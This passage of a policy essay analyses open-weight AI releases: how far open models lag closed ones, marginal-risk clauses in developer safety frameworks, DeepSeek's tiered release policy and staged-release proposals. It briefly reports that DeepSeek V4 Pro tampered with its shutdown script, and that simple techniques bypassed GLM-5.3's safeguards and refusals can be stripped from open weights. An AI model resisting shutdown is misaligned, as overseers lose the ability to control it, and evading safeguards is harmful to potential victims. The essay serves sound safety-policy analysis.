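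The case for including them is that their position could change quickly. MBZUAI, which had already trained large models, set up its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. Sixteen months later, the institute's flagship matched a commercial American model on the index. Other developers can also learn skills from published methods that they can't learn from weights alone. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for efficiently training large models that use only some of their weights for each token. A government or company with plenty of chips could use such tools to train a much stronger model than any Ai2 has published.

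That second argument is weaker than it looks, because chips are usually harder to get than training instructions. Organisations that can afford a frontier training run can also hire people who know how to do one, and DeepSeek and other commercial developers publish a lot about their methods. Restricting Ai2's software would slow a few newcomers but hurt many researchers.

K2 Horizon is the better reason for concern, because a blanket exemption for universities would cover its successors however capable they became. An agreement could instead exempt any developer whose models fall below a set level of capability. That would leave out Olmo, Apertus and Falcon but cover a future K2 model that reached the threshold. Someone would still have to enforce the rule in Abu Dhabi, where the government funds K2 Horizon. MBZUAI presents the model as proof of the UAE's leadership in AI, so the government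 also has a stake in its release. Other governments would probably have to negotiate with the UAE directly, because a pledge written for companies wouldn't bind its government.

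## Does the best open-weight model limit what others' restraint achieves?

Closed developers sometimes withhold a dangerous capability or offer it only behind safeguards. Either restriction loses much of its effect once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The best open-weight model sets the level of capability that anyone can obtain without a developer's permission. By most measures in 2026, that level trailed the best closed models by two to seven months.

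### The argument

Suppose a closed developer could offer a capability to the public but withholds its model, or guards it so well that nobody can misuse it. People can later download an open-weight model with the same capability. For someone able to run that model, the developer's restraint delays access by at most the time between the day the developer could first have offered the capability and the day the download became available.

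The wait may be shorter. The developer might relax its restraint on an earlier day, E, or a rival closed company might offer the capability without comparable safeguards on day R. The general formula is:

length of denial = min(E, O, R) − C

An agreement among closed developers can push back E and R. It has no direct effect on O, so even perfect compliance gains them no more than O − C.

The formula assumes that the open-weight model matches the closed one in the ability that matters, such as hacking. A similar overall score does not guarantee this. The formula also measures only time, though ten weeks are worth far more if defenders use them to repair thousands of flaws.

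### Two cases from 2026

Raschka measures each open-weight model's lag from the date the first closed model to match its score went on public sale. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that model was Claude Fable 5.1, which went on sale on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag (O − C) was 64 days. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.1 completely, people able to run Kimi would still have had a model with similar general ability by early November.

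November is the better date for the floor because Moonshot could still filter requests and close accounts until it released the weights. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot put Kimi on its API, would shorten the gap to 52 days. The match does not depend on one index, since Willison noted another score on launch day that put Kimi slightly ahead of Fable 5.1.

The overall gap given earlier as about three months is 93 days, the age of Kimi's level of ability on 3 December. That includes the 29 days since the weights came out, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The formula should use the lag at release, which varies a lot. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days behind, but it did not raise the floor because Kimi was already stronger.

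The second case concerns hacking. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about five months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build such attacks too. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone with the weights can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3.

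On these dates, Anthropic's restraint kept the ability from capable attackers for about five months, though this may slightly understate the effect. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the comparison is with January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore do the same kind of work less well than Mythos Preview, in which case some of Mythos Preview's ability was still beyond the best open-weight model in September.

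### Why the lag figures differ

Several other groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first public analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Epoch AI found that the overall gap has averaged four months since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. The table applies each lag to a hypothetical capability that appears in a closed model on 1 January 2027.

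| Measurement | Lag | Open-weight match expected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days | 6 March 2027 |
| Overall, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1 May 2027 |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 1 May to 1 August 2027 |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | 1 July to 1 August 2027 |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months | 1 May to 1 July 2027 |
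| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months | 1 September to 1 November 2027 |

Part of the spread comes from the kind of test. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. If that comparison holds up, open-weight models set a higher floor for answering hard technical questions than for carrying out a whole attack.

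The measured lag also depends on when the comparison is made. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Such a jump lengthens the lag until open developers catch up. AISI's July figure could not show this effect because it compares open models with closed ones from before the jump, but Barry's October figure could.

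Private benchmarks probably give longer lags because developers can tune a model towards public tests, deliberately or by accident. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The AISI and Barry figures are the most relevant to an agreement about hacking. None of these figures measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

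All the measurements leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores privately earlier. If a laboratory holds a model for two months before outsiders can test it, the true gap is two months longer than the published one.

### Rules that already include a floor

The EU's code of practice requires companies to protect model weights from theft, but its sixth commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights are public. A company therefore has to protect only models that are at least as capable as the best open-weight model.

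The exemption mostly makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. But it refers to general capabilities, and a model that is weaker overall could still be unusually good at, say, designing proteins. The exemption also covers more models as the best open-weight model improves. A closed model slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro could have become exempt on 4 November 2026 without changing.

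OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safeguards. It sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches either threshold unless the model has sufficient safeguards. But if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

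The last condition works well between closed companies. If two companies had the same clause, only the one with stronger safeguards could relax them, and only to a level still above the other's, so the two could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The condition is much weaker when the rival publishes weights, because users can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, after which almost any filter counts as more protective. OpenAI would then be relying mainly on its own judgement that the overall risk had not risen.

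The framework also lets OpenAI's safety advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" by other companies when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The conditions about public notice and staying ahead of the rival apply only to the separate clause, so a dangerous open-weight release could in principle influence an ordinary decision without any announcement.

GLM-5.3 looks like a plausible trigger. One way to reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking is to automate the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws, which is close to what Fasano and colleagues describe. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra the company's first Critical model for hacking and required stronger safeguards. Astra was well above the floor, so relaxing safeguards would have been hard to justify anyway.

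The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI may change or remove it. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Other companies have accounted for rivals' behaviour in different ways. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the company's adoption of some measures depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause because no particular release has to trigger it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the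 US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, which reduces the need for such a clause.

Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because its main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model cannot do that if a rival's downloadable model already enables the same attack, so each new release by a competitor made the test easier for Meta to pass. The 2026 wording, "substantially contribute", depends less on what rivals have published.

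### How small steps add up

All these provisions judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from models already available. This makes sense for a single decision. If attackers can already download GLM-5.3, forbidding a university to publish a much weaker model would inconvenience researchers and protect almost nobody.

The trouble comes when the comparison point keeps moving. Suppose that novices using today's tools succeed at some dangerous task in 10% of attempts. Developers A and B each refuse to publish a model that would raise this rate by more than five percentage points over the best model available. In January, A publishes a model that raises it to 14%. In March, B compares its own model with A's and publishes, which brings the rate to 18%. They continue taking turns every two months:

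| Month | Developer | Success rate before | Success rate after | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| March | B | 14% | 18% | 4 points |
| May | A | 18% | 22% | 4 points |
| July | B | 22% | 26% | 4 points |
| September | A | 26% | 30% | 4 points |
| November | B | 30% | 34% | 4 points |

Both developers have kept their rule every time, yet the success rate has more than tripled. This didn't require bad faith, because each release gave the other developer a higher starting point. If both had measured against January's 10%, B's first model would have failed the test, since it was eight points above that level. DeepSeek's policy of comparing each candidate with the strongest downloadable model has the same problem, unless it also limits the total increase.

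OpenAI's framework keeps the baseline from drifting by defining the High threshold for biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, however many stronger models have appeared since. But once the best open-weight model has passed the threshold, every capable new model also passes it, including ones that add nothing to what people can already download. Developers would then be tempted to move the date. A better rule might require developers to report both the risk a release adds now and the total risk added since a fixed date. Low added risk could justify an individual release, and governments could tell from a high total that the case-by-case approach was failing.

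Comparing only ability can also miss changes in cost. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was a weaker attacker than Opus, so it might have passed a test of marginal capability. But an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus attempt.

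### Who remains below the floor

The largest open-weight models need hardware and skill that many people lack, so O comes later for those people. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. A hobbyist who will use only a home computer might therefore wait several months longer than a well-funded criminal group. Restraint can still help against the hobbyist after it has stopped working against the group.

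Safeguards on closed services also keep some value after O, because many people misuse whichever model they already use. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a crime and gets a refusal may give up. This protection is weaker than it sounds, though, because several companies run open-weight models as ordinary services, so people can use them without downloading anything. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. A casual user can switch to such a model in minutes and get help, unless the company running it adds its own filters.

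### What defenders gain from a delay

Tom Uren's June 2026 Lawfare column, headed "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot", was somewhat premature. AISI and CAISI both placed GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking that month, clearly behind the best closed models. Uren's position was much stronger by September, when GLM-5.3 was available.

In the months in between, defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time". A flaw that defenders repair before O stays repaired, so a delay of a few months can have a lasting effect. This is the best answer to the view that restraint is pointless because the floor will catch up.

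The lasting benefit of a delay depends on how quickly fixes reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox experiment mentioned earlier, in which GLM-5.3 built attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. A victim only had to load a malicious page for the attacks to be able to steal files and saved passwords. So when defenders use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws, each published fix can help attackers who have GLM-5.3 until users install the fix. Finding flaws before O helps most if the fixes also reach users before O.

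A better open-weight model helps defenders as well as attackers. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 when it was under attack. A small hospital or charity that would never qualify for Project Glasswing can use a downloaded model to check its own systems. But it needs someone with the time to act on the results, and attackers can usually adopt a new tool faster than a hospital can replace old software.

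### Do open models learn from closed ones?

The formula treats O as fixed, as if open-weight developers would reach a capability on the same day whatever closed developers did. That would be wrong if open-weight developers rely on distillation, because they could train on the outputs of a closed model that was on sale, and withholding it could delay the open-weight version. The lags in the table come from a period when the leading companies sold most of their models. If distillation shortened those lags, they would understate how long the best open-weight model would take to match one that nobody outside the company could use.

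There is good evidence that distillation is useful and that people attempt it without permission. Meta trained its open Muse Glimmer on data from its closed Muse Spark models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July, further accusations that Chinese laboratories had stolen American research led the Trump administration to consider sanctions.

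None of this shows how much of the open models' ability came from closed ones. Anthropic's accusation is evidence about what the companies did, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, roughly 1% of the total, yet DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. Z.ai was not among the three companies Anthropic accused in February, and its models went on to lead open-weight models in hacking. Z.ai may still have learned from closed models in other ways, but copying on the scale Anthropic described does not seem necessary for keeping up.

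Mythos Preview offers a rough test of whether open-weight developers need distillation, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. If distillation were essential, they should have struggled to reproduce the model's main ability, but Z.ai reproduced it in about five months, a normal lag for 2026. However, Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 and other strong closed models that were available in the meantime. The lag in hacking is also longer than the overall lag, as one would expect if restrictions slowed copying, though the April jump explains that equally well.

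Closed developers probably slow the progress of the best open-weight models somewhat when they withhold their own, but the evidence does not support an estimate of how much. Suppose an open-weight equivalent of a withheld model would have arrived in five months, and withholding delayed it by another two. The capability would then be unavailable for seven months instead of five, and later open-weight models might be delayed as well. Closed developers would get that benefit only if they all withheld comparable models, because an open-weight developer needs only one good model to distill from.

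## What can be promised before release?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can promise to test the model, delay its release, remove a dangerous ability or keep the model closed, and others can still hold it to that promise. A board can refuse approval, a regulator can order a delay, and an outside tester who finds something alarming can urge the company to stop, but after publication they can only punish the developer.

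The most useful promises are conditions on publishing the weights, such as a test the model must pass or a period the developer must wait. Z.ai applied such conditions to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when it launched the model but held back the weights. In December, DeepSeek went further and wrote down in advance the conditions under which it would not publish a model's weights at all.

### What DeepSeek tests

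DeepSeek's policy summary of 3 December requires one approval for a hosted service and another for weights. Both depend on four areas of risk, which Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) and Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) describe in some detail:

- Cyberattacks, meaning the ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, where a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, spread or use a weapon.
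- Harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or the few who make especially important decisions.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer depends on how the company plans to release the model. Filters count as safeguards for a hosted service, but if DeepSeek intends to publish a model's weights, it repeats the tests with the filters switched off.

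*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently depending on whether it is inclined to do so. This makes sense for a model that people run as released, but it is less reassuring for published weights, because someone who modifies the model can train the inclination into it. When DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model, it should give much more weight to what the model can do than to how it normally behaves.

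For each danger, DeepSeek records how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds to existing risk. It also records the cumulative contribution, according to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). This partly addresses the problem of small steps that add up. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, as ChinaTechNews notes, so no particular total would automatically stop a release.

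### The three tiers

DeepSeek places each model in a tier by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that developers offer only through a controlled service. It compares them separately in each risk area and ignores overall rankings, because a model with unremarkable average scores could still be the best available at hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
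|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The ordinary safety assessment, including tests without server-side safeguards |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, further safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin, a written internal record of it, and approval from the ethics committee |

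A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with outcomes DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company takes these outcomes from the Chinese Framework 2.0 and uses five red lines across its four areas. At L2 it prioritises safeguards that keep working after release, which favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding a filter.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the staff who evaluate models organisationally independent of those who manage releases, which should make it harder for a product team to pressure the testers. This separation does less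 to protect the final decision from internal pressure, because the committee consists of employees, some of whom may have spent months building the model.

The safety margin at L3 is the hardest part of the policy for outsiders to assess. DeepSeek has to record the margin internally but does not commit to publishing the full analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the margin is large or how the staff measured it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping someone make a pathogen could itself help someone make one. This justifies withholding the analysis from the public, but not from a regulator or an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential.

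A less obvious weakness of L1 is that a rival's dangerous release can lower the requirements for DeepSeek, because the tier depends on what others have published. Suppose another company publishes a model that crosses a red line for hacking. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model would then be L1 in that area, so the tier would not require a red-line analysis even if the model crossed the same line. DeepSeek could reply that attackers would use the stronger model, and often they would, but the two models may have different weaknesses, and DeepSeek's may be much cheaper to run.

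The tiers would probably have made little difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would have been rated L1 throughout based on Concordia AI's results. DeepSeek might decide in its ordinary assessment to delay publication because the model tampered with its shutdown script, but the tampering would not affect the model's tier, which is based on comparative ability.

### One imagined model

A hypothetical model shows how the tiers work. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each risk area, with higher scores meaning greater dangerous ability. (Real assessments would be less tidy.)

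| Risk area | New model | Best downloadable model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 66 | 88 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 48 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 81 | 70 | 79 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 52 | 75 | L1 |

DeepSeek could approve this model for its own service if filters and monitoring kept the risks acceptable. But if it wants to release the weights, reaching L3 in a single area triggers the strictest condition. The testers switch off the filters and find that the model can plan and run a large persuasion campaign with little human help. They judge the remaining risk too close to the red line, so the company cannot publish the weights.

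DeepSeek's options then include pausing the release, switching to another version and removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Suppose DeepSeek retrains the model without some of the material that made it so persuasive, and the model's manipulation score falls from 81 to 74. Its manipulation and cyberattack scores are now both L2, so the committee can approve publication if the red-line analysis is satisfactory and the other L2 conditions are met.

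Before the committee meets, a competitor publishes weights that score 75 for cyberattacks and 78 for manipulation. DeepSeek's model hasn't changed, but it now scores below the best downloadable model in every area, so it is L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. A company that dislikes the conditions at L2 could sometimes avoid them by waiting a few weeks for a rival to publish first.

The original model was L3 for manipulation because it scored 81 and the best closed model scored 79. A gap that small could come from the choice of questions, so whoever chooses the test could move the model up or down a tier. This is a good reason for DeepSeek to keep its testers independent and for outsiders to want to see the test. Even a well-chosen test may predict real misuse poorly.

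### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. It published the weights two weeks later, on 28 August, although Interconnects' index gives the date as 4 September. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, present the case as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.ai opened access more widely, and Z.ai released the weights last, after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

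The order of these steps is sensible because no early tester needed a copy of the weights that could leak. Until the last day, Z.ai could also have decided to keep GLM-5.3 closed, which is probably the main benefit of the delay if the company was willing to do so. Testers have much less influence when the wait ends on a fixed date than when it ends only once they are satisfied.

Two weeks is enough time for a security company to try the model on its own software and repair the worst flaws it finds. The developer can also add refusal training, or discover that the model's existing refusals are easy to defeat. But it can't do much about knowledge the model gained during its main training run, since filtering that data properly means training a new model. Most users also won't have installed the security company's fixes within two weeks. By comparison, the defenders with access to Claude Mythos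 Preview had months.

The later tests by Anthropic and Epoch AI show that the delay neither removed the model's hacking ability nor made its refusals hard to bypass. The delay may have helped particular defenders prepare. To measure that benefit, an outsider would need to know which flaws the partners found and how many were fixed before the weights came out.

The wait also cost Z.ai little, since being the only seller of a model brings in money. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service for almost as long. The GLM-5.3 delay therefore shows that an open-weight developer can pause a release for safety reasons, but it is weak evidence that one would accept a delay of several months.

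### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a more general method for deciding whether to publish. It differs from DeepSeek's tiers in that the main comparison is with a level of harm, and other companies' models are only one consideration. A developer puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Assessment | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that users have modified to remove safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards |
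| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by sites that distribute weights | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers, allow approved downloads, or offer the model as a service while the assessment continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release until a new assessment |

The yellow-zone rules differ most from those for closed models, because identity checks and request filters work only while the weights remain private. Yellow will therefore often mean that the developer should not publish the weights yet. Letting approved users download them is the riskiest option. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked.

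If a published model is later found to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues say the response must come from others, such as the sites that distribute the weights and the people who defend likely targets. They also recommend new tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the training method, the tools available to the model or the form of release. Under that rule, as under DeepSeek's, good test results for a hosted model would not be enough to justify offering its weights for download.

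The framework gives three reasons for setting lower thresholds for open weights. People run published models in many more settings, often without monitoring. More kinds of people can misuse them, from ordinary users with a ready-made jailbreak to organisations with the resources of an AI company. The developer also has to consider what a skilled person could modify the model to do, which may be considerably more than it does at release.

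An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a government will tolerate a model that lets novices succeed at some dangerous task in up to 15% of attempts. If filters on a hosted service stop 80% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, the model without filters could have a success rate as high as 75%, since a fifth of 75% is 15%. If the weights are published, users can avoid the filters completely, so the limit is 15%. If fine-tuning would raise the model's success rate by half, the developer should not publish a model that scores above 10% as released.

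Tse and colleagues also consider a society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better security software or compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA could make it safe to publish a more capable model. Open weights may help build that resilience by giving defenders better tools, and the framework allows thresholds to rise as resilience improves. But a published model reaches every country at once, and a threshold that suits a country with excellent cyber defences might be much too high for one whose hospitals run old software.

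Developers choose a zone by judging all these factors together, with no separate pass mark for each. This is realistic, since a good defence in one place can make up for a weakness elsewhere, but it also means that two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues accept that companies will reach different conclusions, but a regulator would need something more definite before accusing one of breaking a promise. The framework would work better as a guide for writing a binding rule than as the rule itself.

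DeepSeek's tiers are more definite in this respect, because anyone with access to the models can at least check which scores higher. They also cover loss of control, which Tse and colleagues, citing a lack of evidence, leave out of their list of risks that publishing weights makes worse. But the zones deal better with a model that is dangerous but no more capable than others, because a model that crosses a red line belongs in the red zone even if people can already download a stronger one. A developer could combine the two methods by using DeepSeek's comparisons to decide how thoroughly to test and fixed red lines to decide whether to publish.

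### Who can check the tests

Publishing weights makes invented test results easier to detect. DeepSeek promises that the model card for each release will confirm that it completed its assessment, list the risks it covered, summarise the results and explain the decision. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests without guardrails and compare the results. A company that expects independent researchers to test its model within days has a strong reason not to invent results.

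But the check comes too late to stop the release. Concordia AI published its assessment of V4 Pro 104 days after DeepSeek released the model. The same work could have affected the decision to release if Concordia had done it in July and DeepSeek had promised to wait for the results. Repeating the tests also would not reveal how large a margin DeepSeek had required at L3, or whether the committee had overruled its own staff.

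Neither company guarantees that an independent tester will get access before release. Z.ai used outside partners for GLM-5.3 but chose them itself, and DeepSeek's committee can invite experts but doesn't have to. A stronger promise would name an evaluator, or at least a procedure for choosing one, and guarantee that evaluator a minimum number of days with the model. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal workings, since an attacker who downloads the model will have the same access. The developer could provide this on its own computers, so that auditors wouldn't need their own copy.

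The promise also depends on secure storage, because a model that DeepSeek withholds at L3 is safe from public misuse only as long as nobody steals or leaks it. The policy includes a commitment to protect models against theft and unauthorised release, which was missing from the Chinese industry pledge of 2024. DeepSeek has usually published its best work, so this protection could become much more important if it starts withholding models.

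### What a breach would cost

The policy is DeepSeek's own internal framework, so if the company published an L3 model without an adequate margin, it would face embarrassment but no penalty under the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek can also change the rules. Guancha reported on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website the day after it went up, and relied on copies others had saved. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a correction, but a promise that exists only on the developer's website is easy to withdraw. DeepSeek could avoid this by lodging dated copies with a regulator or an independent institute.

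DeepSeek's incentives to keep the promise will depend on the tier. A model that matches the best closed systems would earn a lot as a paid service, so the company might willingly withhold its weights. (This would depart from what Liang Wenfeng told investors in May, that DeepSeek did not keep a better model for itself.) The promise is harder to keep at L2, where the company could lead the open models but still trails the closed ones. Publishing is then the most attractive way to win users, and each week of further testing gives a rival time to publish first.

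Courts could make it more expensive for developers to break their promises, even without a new safety law. If someone used a published model to attack a hospital, and a court applied the standard of reasonable care that Dario Amodei supports, the developer's own policy would be useful evidence. A company that skipped a test it had publicly called necessary would struggle to argue that the test was unreasonable. Because of this risk, cautious lawyers might stop their companies from publishing precise policies at all, so the law would probably also need to require companies to have one.

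### A joint promise among rivals

A developer that waits for outside tests may lose users to one that doesn't, so companies might find it easier to promise to wait if their rivals do too. Suppose two rivals, A and B, have similar models, and each can either publish at once or wait 60 days for testing. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B waits | B publishes at once |
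|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A publishes at once | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If this happens only once, each company does better by publishing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer the result in which they both wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But AI companies release new models every few months, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Let *d* be the value a company places on its next release compared with the current one. If both always wait, the total for each is:

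3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

If A breaks the agreement and B refuses to wait again, A gets 4 now and 2 on each later occasion:

4 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 4 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*)

Waiting is at least as good for A when *d* is 1/2 or more. With these numbers, a company should keep the agreement if it cares about its next release at least half as much as this one. A company close to running out of money might care less than that.

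Everyone can see when a company has published a model's weights, which helps an agreement of this kind. Skipping a test is easier to hide, so the signatories would need an outside evaluator to confirm that each model had completed the same tests. They would also need a common standard. If they all copied DeepSeek's tiers, the least careful company could publish first and move everyone else's similar models down to L1. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would avoid this because it would not depend on what any member had published.

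Companies outside the agreement are harder to deal with. If one of them published an equally capable model, the signatories would keep losing users while their restraint protected fewer people each week. They would probably insist on a clause releasing them from the wait. The clause could apply only after the evaluator confirms that the outsider's model is at least as dangerous in the area that caused the delay. For example, an outsider's release of a strong essay-writing model would not allow a signatory to publish a model delayed for its hacking ability.

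Hacking is probably the best subject for a first agreement of this sort. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and Alibaba and Tencent have both announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, according to Guancha. These companies are already accepting some of the disadvantages of restraint separately. A shared test and a minimum wait would add to those disadvantages, but each company would also know that its main competitors were waiting.

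## Can tests before release predict later misuse?

Tests before release can show that a model is dangerous and how its danger compares with that of models people already have. They are much worse at showing that a model will stay harmless, because people who download the weights can train the model further, connect it to better tools and keep trying for years. A developer that promises to publish only models below some level of danger therefore has to estimate how dangerous others could make each model, and may fail to keep the promise if that estimate is too low.

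### Testing what others could make of a model

A developer that tests a model exactly as it plans to publish it learns how the model will behave for people who leave it unchanged, but the results can badly understate what the model knows. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's staff trained the model further, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%.

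Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests set only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. To get closer to the upper bound, the developer has to modify the model as a capable attacker would and measure the result. DeepSeek's tests with the filters switched off do not do this, since they still measure the model as published. The number of modified versions also grows after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passed its tests can have later versions, modified by others, that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for testing those versions before people use them.

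The estimate also depends on which attacker the developer assumes. A hobbyist with one graphics card and a well-funded team that includes biologists would get very different results from the same weights. Zhang complains that developers routinely leave this assumption unstated, and proposes that they describe the attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. At present, two companies could both report a low risk while assuming quite different attackers.

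### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. The researchers acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

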